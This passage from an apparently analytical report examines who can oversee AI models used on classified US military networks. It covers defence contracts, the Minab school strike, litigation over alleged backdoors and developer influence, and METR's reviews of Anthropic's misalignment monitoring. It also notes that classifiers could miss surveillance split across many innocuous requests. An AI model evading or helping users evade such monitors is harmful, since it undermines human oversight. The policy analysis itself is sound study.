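The number of cleared researchers matters because people can read only a small share of a model's outputs. Suppose military users generate 100,000 outputs a day and five researchers each read ten an hour for eight hours. The researchers would see 400 outputs, or 0.4 percent, so they would depend on classifiers to select the ones that need review. Classifiers built to detect forbidden uses would not flag a misleading summary of a fuelling report. They might also miss surveillance if users spread it over thousands of requests that each looked ordinary.

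Being able to end the contract is a poor substitute for being able to stop a single use. Ending it would cut off every user, including those who did nothing wrong, and OpenAI would first have to discover the violation.

### Google, xAI and other suppliers

According to Biddle, the agreements that Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the Defense Department in July 2025 allowed the department to share benchmark datasets with the companies and brief them on its missions. In return, the companies would forecast risks from upcoming models, comment on the department's AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI.

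None of this involves reading the outputs that users get in their daily work. It could still teach a developer a lot about what the military wants from a model, and a benchmark might expose a fault before deployment.

The department later agreed terms with Google and xAI for classified networks. Unlike OpenAI's, the papers released so far for those two companies contain no section on oversight. Google and xAI may still have an oversight role, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements when Biddle wrote in September. The Intercept's documents do not cover the department's other AI suppliers.

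### Review by users and inspectors

The person who requests an output is the first to review it, whatever the developer's contract allows. She can reject or rewrite a bad summary, but she can't change the model. Her supervisor may check the finished report against its sources, and the usual standards for intelligence analysis still apply to the report.

Managers can unintentionally weaken this review. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The rule concerned a platform for unclassified work, and the official, who admitted that the tool was "not perfect", wanted people to learn to use it. But staff under such an order have less reason to report that a model is wasting their time.

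The rules in force in 2026 put most of the responsibility on the government. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law and the department's policies set the limits, so the department's staff must apply them. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires rigorous testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under realistic conditions before deployment. It would cover a model that steers a drone, but not one that summarises reports.

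The Defense Department also has an inspector general, who investigates waste, abuse and misconduct and has a legal right to see its records. An inspector could find out what an analyst asked, what the model answered, and who approved the result. But the Inspector General Act allows the secretary to block an investigation involving operational plans or intelligence if he decides that national security requires it, and Congress must then receive an explanation. A separate law protects contractors' employees from retaliation for reporting serious mismanagement or danger to the inspector general or to Congress, though they must still handle classified information properly.

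Inspectors have an independence that the users and the developer lack. But they normally arrive after something has gone wrong, and explaining why a model made a particular mistake may require knowledge of its training that only the developer has.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. Amnesty International counted more than 150 people killed, including at least 120 children, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

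US Central Command used Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. Maven used Claude and other AI tools to suggest targets, rank them by importance and match them with weapons. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

That pace has led some people to doubt that anyone checked the targets properly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, who set up Project Maven, asked of such a list, "are they the right targets?" Automation bias makes the concern reasonable, but the rate alone doesn't show how long people spent on each target. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Officers may also have prepared many of the targets before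 the war began.

Accounts of the cause differ. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

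In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what part Claude had played. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. But he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the model was used. The objection is fair with respect to the company's own knowledge, but he may have relied on assurances from the military. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military also said that humans made the final calls.

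Amodei's statement is strong evidence that Anthropic could learn little about Claude's role in classified work. More than three months after one of the most serious incidents Claude might have been involved in, Anthropic could not say whether Claude had helped select the target, let alone whether it had made a mistake. If Claude had made one, Anthropic would have had no way to find the fault and train a later model to avoid it.

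The statement gives no information about the cause of the strike. An old database might have listed the school as a military building, and officers might have approved the target without Claude's involvement. Claude might instead have repeated the old entry without pointing out its date, or flagged a doubt that somebody ignored. Investigators could distinguish these possibilities with the target file, the dates of the images, the record of prompts and outputs, and the names of those who approved the strike, but any such records belong to the government and its contractors.

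It is also far from certain that a developer with access would have prevented the strike. Anthropic's engineers might have noticed that a model was treating old records as current, but they would have had no particular reason to know that one building in Minab was a school.

### Whether a developer's influence is a security risk

The department's case against Anthropic began with the fear that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael made this argument in a memorandum of 2 March, where he also argued that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The department had also demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

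Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for the fear of interference. By the time she ruled on 27 August, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. She noted that the department's record did not explain why its own tests would fail to catch hidden biases. She held that the law at issue covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

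The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result on 25 September, under a broader law, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. They reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The law applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its use, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference.

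Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not persuade the majority. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". This is the strongest part of the government's argument, because an office that never installs new models will soon fall behind, and one that installs them has to accept whatever the developer has taught them, apart from what testing catches.

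Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at people who subvert a product by deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, adds that the majority's reading creates uncertainty for any company with restrictions in its licence. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

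The majority's point about training applies to every developer, and OpenAI says it has more influence after deployment than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI can update classifiers while the military is using its model, whereas Anthropic could only rely on its contract. The department still signed with OpenAI, most likely because it cares less about a developer's technical influence than about who decides which uses are acceptable. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", and the majority also emphasised that Anthropic had refused a term the department considered essential. The undisclosed parts of OpenAI's contract may limit the company's influence more than its public account suggests.

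The argument for involving the developer is that it has relevant expertise. In a January email to the department, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had offered joint research to make AI more reliable for autonomous weapons, and that the department had not accepted. The lawsuit concerned limits on use, not access to outputs, but the same expertise would help the developer review outputs. A developer sees how its model fails for many customers, so it might recognise a wider fault from one bad summary that an analyst would dismiss as a slip.

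The developer could be allowed to read outputs without being able to change anything, and neither side's argument rules this out. Cleared company staff could read a sample of outputs on the department's own network and report what they found, but they could not disable anything during an operation, and the department would decide whether to install a new model. The company could still use what its staff learned to train the next version, which the majority might see as more influence, and each additional reader could leak secrets. These risks are smaller than those of giving a company live control.

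A developer has to ask someone to find out how its model performed in combat, and after what happened to Anthropic, it may also hesitate to ask for fear that the question will count against it. Michael's memorandum gave as a reason for distrust that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during a military operation. The record does not show whether the question was about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

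Heidy Khlaaf, who called for independent assessment (section 6), would not leave that assessment to developers in any case. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Her objection is sound where a company is the only judge, but weaker where its staff are among several reviewers, since an independent assessor would still benefit from their knowledge of how the model was trained.

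The department now uses models from several companies, which partly addresses its dependence on any one developer. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake. If one company's new version behaves badly, users can switch to another model. They can also compare two models' summaries of the same report, although models often make the same mistakes.

### How redaction limits the evidence

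The government blacked out much of the 400 pages it gave The Intercept, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The redactions include descriptions of work added to the contracts after 2025 and the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment, except its title. The dispute over refusal rates showed that even the readable text may not be final.

The California case is much better documented because the government put its entire administrative record on the public docket. A declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector supplies most of the information about access to Claude that the record lacks. He had an interest in showing that the company had no control, but the department had strong reason to contradict him and did not. It even relied on his description of its own testing.

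OpenAI had the opposite interest, to emphasise how much control it kept, because it published its account while defending a new military contract against critics. No opponent has tested that account in court, and the government removed the entire section most likely to explain what OpenAI's researchers may see and what they may stop.

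## Records of expert review carried out in secret

Outsiders cannot yet check how well the government reviews AI outputs on classified networks. But small groups with access to secrets were judging ciphers, forecasts, warheads and claims about other countries' weapons long before language models existed. In a few of these cases, the public later learned whether the reviewers were right.

### Two views of secrecy and error

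Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that secrecy leaves too few people to notice mistakes. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work, and expects the first company that builds one to keep it secret for some months. Only "a few dozen people" would be responsible for checking whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each of them could leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system with the wrong goals that this group believes is safe.

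He used to think that openness would speed up a race and that the least careful competitor would win it. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that foreign spies will learn what the public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He would still keep a model's weights from terrorists. But he wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and to publish their reasons for thinking those models safe. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems, although the same few people would still make the decisions.

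Kokotajlo says he is not confident in this forecast, and his best-known historical example is partly evidence against it. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Working in secret, this small group did the calculations, argued about them and correctly concluded that it would not. Kokotajlo expects an AI project to have fewer calculations and more speculation to go on. That is a fair reply, and it also applies to much output review, since nobody can calculate whether a summary's tone is right.

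On the other view, a secret institution can make up for its small numbers by paying capable people to attack its own work for a long time. NSA did this with a cipher called Skipjack, on a scale few university departments could have afforded. According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), "dozens of adversarial evaluators" tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. NSA deliberately included some with less experience, so that old habits would not limit what they tried.

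### The Skipjack cipher

In April 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The chip would scramble each call with an algorithm called Skipjack. It would also send a 128-bit packet containing a copy of the call's key, encrypted with a second key. Two government agencies would each hold half of this second key, an arrangement known as key escrow.

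NSA kept Skipjack secret, so people had to take its strength on trust. To reassure them, NIST invited 11 outside experts to study the cipher, provided that they got a clearance and reported publicly without revealing how it worked. Six declined. One of the five who accepted, David Maher of AT&T, was already working on a telephone that used the chip containing the cipher.

The five reviewers met for three days in June and three in July, did some work separately in between, and published their report on 28 July. They wrote that an evaluation on NSA's scale would take many years of work, so they concentrated on how NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added several tests of their own. They found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. Trying every key would also be impractical for a long time. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard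 cipher of the day, so it had 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what trying every DES key cost then.

NSA staff had also briefed the panel on the packet that carried the key. But parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so the panel left its verdict on the whole system for a later report.

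In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze (2011) recalls that when he was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of a related device to take home and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He could not see inside the device, and most criticisms of Clipper at the time were either political or required classified information. He asked what would stop someone from using the cipher without sending a valid packet, which he could test by experiment.

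Before it would decrypt anything, the receiving chip tested the packet using a short number called a checksum. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random packet had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer could keep trying packets until the chip accepted one. The caller would then have Skipjack's full protection, and the police would find nothing useful in the packet. NSA had already told outsiders how long the checksum was, so Blaze needed no secret information to find the flaw.

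NIST (1994) replied in June that the government had met its "basic design objective", which was secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps. The flaw did not let strangers listen to anyone's calls, and a criminal could already have used another cipher. But the government built Clipper to give police access, and users could now avoid that access. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his paper, because key escrow required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

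The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues published their first notes on the cipher the next day, according to the list in their *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). A week later they had broken a version with three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits, removed. They report in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998) that an ordinary computer could recover this version's key in seconds.

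Their best-known attack came soon afterwards. Skipjack scrambles each block of text in 32 rounds. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) proved that when two messages differ in a particular way, certain differences can never appear between them 24 rounds later, whatever the key. An attacker can therefore rule out any trial key that seems to produce one of those differences. With enough pairs of messages, this finds the key to a 31-round version four times faster than trying every key.

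A factor of four is a very small improvement, as the attack still takes about 2^78 steps and needs some 2.3 million terabytes of memory. It also does not extend to all 32 rounds, because each pair would then rule out too few keys to justify the work of analysing it. After seven years of public study, no practical way to break the full cipher was known.

Supporters of secret review can point to that record. NSA's evaluators assessed the cipher correctly, the panel was right to believe them, and some of the world's best cryptographers could not overturn the verdict with a partly new method. Outsiders also made mistakes. Another team published attacks on Skipjack, and in 2001 a researcher showed that several of them did not work.

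Kokotajlo's side can cite the packet as evidence. Five cleared experts with access to the classified details had not reported the flaw, and one outsider found it with a borrowed device. The difference was in what each of them set out to examine. A panel that checked the submarine office's preference labels could likewise approve every label without looking at the raters' instructions on what to prefer.

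The one-round gap between the best attack and the full cipher is harder to interpret. NSA may have known exactly how many rounds the cipher needed, or it may have been lucky. Its evaluation records would probably settle the question, but it has not published them.

### Forecasts with and without secrets

Intelligence analysts make predictions that can be checked against later events, so their accuracy is easier to measure than that of most secret work. In 2013 and 2014, American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market in which staff with access to classified information bet on world events. The Good Judgment Project, a research team competing in a government-funded forecasting tournament, asked volunteers with only public information many of the same questions. Goldstein and colleagues compared the two groups' forecasts on 139 questions.

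They used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The project's best method scored 34.7 percent better than the intelligence market. News stories rounded this to 30 percent, and many people concluded that amateurs reading newspapers had forecast better than professionals with access to secret information.

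Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) argues that much of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts. The result depends heavily on which of the project's methods one compares with the intelligence market:

| Good Judgment Project method | Accuracy compared with the intelligence market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted combination | 34.7% better |
| Its own prediction market | About the same |
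| Simple average of forecasters | Notably worse |

The best combination took each chosen person's latest forecast and gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and certain psychological traits. It then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. A common way to do this is to raise the odds to a power, a:

new odds = (p / (1 − p))^a

If the combined forecast is 70 percent and a is 2, the odds rise from 2.33 to 5.44, and the new forecast is 84 percent. The reasoning is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, so the average is too cautious. If 84 percent is the true chance, the expected Brier score improves from 0.152 to 0.131, about 14 percent, without any new information.

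The intelligence agencies could have done the same with their own analysts' forecasts, but no published study shows how well that would have worked. One clue is a quotation in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which puts the project's margin over the intelligence market at 25 to 30 percent. The project's "superforecasters", its most accurate volunteers, beat its own market by about the same margin. People often credit superforecasters with beating the analysts too, but the company that grew out of the project confirmed to Arb Research that the comparison had no group made up only of superforecasters.

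The fairest comparison is therefore between markets, and the result was roughly a tie. Access to secrets gave the cleared staff no visible advantage. Secrets may add little to the kind of questions that newspapers cover, or they may have helped while something else held the analysts back. One possible obstacle is the small number of traders. In a comment on the Arb Research review, a co-writer of a white paper on forecasting notes that a market needs many traders to work well and that a classified market can never have many. Outsiders also don't know whether the analysts were betting on their own subjects. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

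The same comment mentions experiments on the secrecy heuristic, a tendency to treat secret information as better than public information. A cleared rater with this tendency might prefer a summary based on an intercepted message to one based on a port's published timetable, even if the timetable is more reliable.

Analysts rarely use markets and make most of their forecasts in written reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared such reports with the intelligence market. Because the reports used phrases like "it is likely that", the researchers had other analysts read them and state the probability that each phrase implied. The market was more accurate than those probabilities, and reading the reports did not improve the readers' own forecasts on average.

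But the figures depended on who was reading the reports. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel (2019) found that the probabilities a reader took from the reports were about as accurate as that reader's personal forecasts, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Average Brier scores for the same body of reporting ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the study may have measured the readers more than the reports. Five analysts labelling summaries could similarly disagree about whether "likely" in a summary is faithful to "probable" in its source.

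Mandel and Barnes avoided this problem in their 2014 study of Canadian intelligence, the source of the 1,514 forecasts that Friedman cited in section 3. The analysts in that unit had attached numerical probabilities to their judgements, so nobody had to guess what the words meant. The analysts were very accurate and distinguished well between events that happened and events that did not, with senior analysts doing this better than junior ones. They were underconfident, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy, but a simple statistical adjustment removed much of this underconfidence.

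These forecasts are probably the most encouraging evidence about the judgement of cleared staff, but they came from one unit, many were easy, and no outsiders answered the same questions. The unit was also unusual in writing down numbers that somebody could later score. If events given a 75 percent chance happen nine times in ten, a manager who has the numbers can see this and correct for it, but would probably never notice it without them.

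### Two rival weapons laboratories

The United States has two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of its warheads, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. The government set up Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Each is responsible for particular warheads and has its own designers, computer models and traditions.

When one laboratory proposes a significant change to a warhead, specialists from the other examine the design, run their own calculations and ask questions that the first team must answer. Both laboratories also take part in a yearly assessment of whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. Congress requires each laboratory's director to appoint a "red team" that challenges the laboratory's own conclusions and considers the other's findings. Everyone involved has a clearance, but the two laboratories compete for money and prestige, so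 each has a reason to examine the other's work closely.

The National Academies reviewed this system in a 2015 report, *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*. Its committee judged that peer review of the nuclear components was healthy. It was more worried about design, because the laboratories had not carried a competition from first idea to working prototype for more than two decades. It recommended new competitions, partly to maintain designers' skills. Labelling raises a similar worry, because an analyst who only ever chooses between a model's summaries may slowly get worse at noticing what a good summary would have contained.

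The committee could judge how the reviews worked, but it had no recent nuclear test results to check their conclusions against. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so no warhead that has passed review since then has been exploded to see whether it works as the reviewers expect. Reviewers rely on old test data, smaller experiments and simulation, and the two laboratories draw on much of the same history.

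That shared history limits what a second team can add. Two laboratories that each catch 80 percent of faults would together catch 96 percent if their misses were independent. If half of each laboratory's misses came from a shared assumption, they would catch only 89 percent, and adding a third laboratory with the same assumption could not raise the total above 90 percent.

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, has no equivalent rival to review its work, so it has to find reviewers among its own staff or invite them from elsewhere. The submarine office is more like Sandia. It could ask another intelligence agency to have its analysts label a sample of the same summaries, but more people would then know the secret.

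### Iraq's missing weapons

Several teams also reviewed American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion, but in March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The commission had access to classified files and knew whether Iraq had had such weapons, because inspectors had by then searched the country.

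The inquiry found that analysts had shared an assumption that Iraq was still hiding weapons. This was reasonable at first, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. But the analysts came to demand proof that the weapons did not exist, and treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden them successfully. Satellite pictures also seemed to show more activity at suspected chemical sites. The analysts did not know that the satellites were taking more pictures, which may have accounted for part of the increase.

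The rules that protected sources made such mistakes harder to catch. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories came from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him, although American intelligence had almost no direct contact with him before the war. The design effect in section 2 implies that 100 reports with perfectly correlated errors carry only as much information as one. An analyst can correct for this only if she knows that the reports share a source, and the commission found that descriptions of sources were often too vague to reveal it. Some CIA officers had doubts about Curveball, but the senior officials who repeated his claims did not hear about those doubts.

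The president's daily intelligence briefings made things worse. According to the commission, their headlines and repetition gave the impression of many confirming reports when there were very few sources. A model that summarises a hundred classified reports could create the same impression, and raters who see only the summary and the reports might well mark it as accurate. To notice the problem, they would need to know where the reports came from, which is often the most closely guarded information.

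Disagreement between agencies did some good. Experts at the Department of Energy thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were badly suited to enriching uranium, and they were right. The main intelligence estimate recorded their dissent, but the majority view prevailed. From October 2002, the agencies had copies of documents about a supposed uranium deal between Iraq and Niger, but failed to examine them properly. The International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents in February 2003 and announced in early March that they were forgeries.

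This last episode strongly supports Kokotajlo, since an outside body quickly found what cleared staff had missed for months. The affair as a whole supports him less strongly, because many foreign governments with their own intelligence services also believed that Iraq had kept some weapons. Showing the evidence to thousands more people would have exposed the forged documents sooner, but it would have done little to change an assumption that most of them shared.

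### METR and the withheld examples

A company can also restrict what reviewers see for commercial reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* on its models. One part argues that there is little danger of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The argument relies partly on automated monitoring of Claude's behavior inside the company. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which avoided the risk of a leak by another human reviewer.

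METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less faith in the safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

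Members of the public who read only the redacted report would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring. One case cannot show how often this happens, and Anthropic may have had good security reasons for each omission. But a description of how a monitor failed is both useful to an attacker and embarrassing to the company, so the material an organisation most needs to protect will often be what makes it look worst. The same would be true of the submarine office's list of its model's errors.

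Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Later reviewers had more freedom. Akinai (2026) reports on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic also gave up the right to block publication of their risk analysis.

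Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information and used it heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

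Much like readers of the Skipjack report in 1993, readers of that assessment cannot check the verdict of a few experts who saw the evidence. But they know roughly how much is missing. Few official accounts of classified testing include this information, and NNSA's tests of Claude (section 6) came with no list of what was missing.

METR has also disagreed with the company that gives it access, though nobody yet knows whether its judgements are right. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the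 company's own threshold for early warning.

### What separates the better cases from the worse

| Case | Rival reviewers | Results to check against | What reviewers could examine | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack cipher | Yes, inside NSA | Yes, after 1998 | The cipher, in depth | Full design |
| Clipper's escrow system | None known | Yes, from 1994 | Panel postponed its verdict | Device lent to an outsider |
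| Canadian forecasts | None | Yes | One unit's forecasts | Overall scores |
| Nuclear warheads | Yes, two laboratories | None since 1992 | Whole nuclear design | General findings |
| Iraq's weapons | Several agencies | Yes, after 2003 | Often not the sources | Commission's report |
| Anthropic's risks | METR | None yet | Internal report, later much more | Verdicts and some evidence |

Competition among the agencies that studied Iraq was not enough to prevent error, because they shared an assumption and, without always knowing it, a source. NSA's evaluators worked for the same employer as the cipher's designer but still did well, probably because their job was to break the cipher and a successful attack would have been unmistakable. Before the war, nobody could show that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction as conclusively as an attack can show that a cipher is broken.

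Of the four features, known results have the best support. The Canadian analysts had no rivals, but somebody could score their forecasts and see which way they erred. The submarine office could do the same for facts with little effort. It could keep its raters' labels on summaries of predictions and uncertain reports, then compare them a year or two later with what the ships did. This would not work for judgements of tone or usefulness, because later events won't show whether those were right.

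A wide remit matters most for catching faults that fall between two teams' jobs, as the Clipper flaw did. Disclosure works more slowly, and it came five years too late to affect the panel's verdict on Skipjack and two years too late in the case of Iraq. The prospect of disclosure may make reviewers more careful, though none of these cases tests that.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, and these six are far from a random sample. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that many scholars and officials think critics of American intelligence generalise from a handful of failures. No one can tell whether this view is right, because the agencies do not systematically score their estimates.

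Uneven disclosure could greatly distort the public record of secret reviews. Suppose agencies carry out 100 secret reviews and five fail badly. If every failure leads to a public inquiry but only one success in 20 becomes public, outsiders will hear of five failures and about five successes, and may conclude that half of all secret reviews fail. An agency can also bias the record the other way by releasing a success and keeping quiet about a failure that nobody else has noticed. NSA published Skipjack only after the government had abandoned Clipper. In 2011, Blaze believed Skipjack was still the only cipher of its kind that NSA had ever released, so its good result is weak evidence about the others in the same family.

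An agency could make its record more informative by choosing at random, before any results are in, which of its reviews it will later publish.
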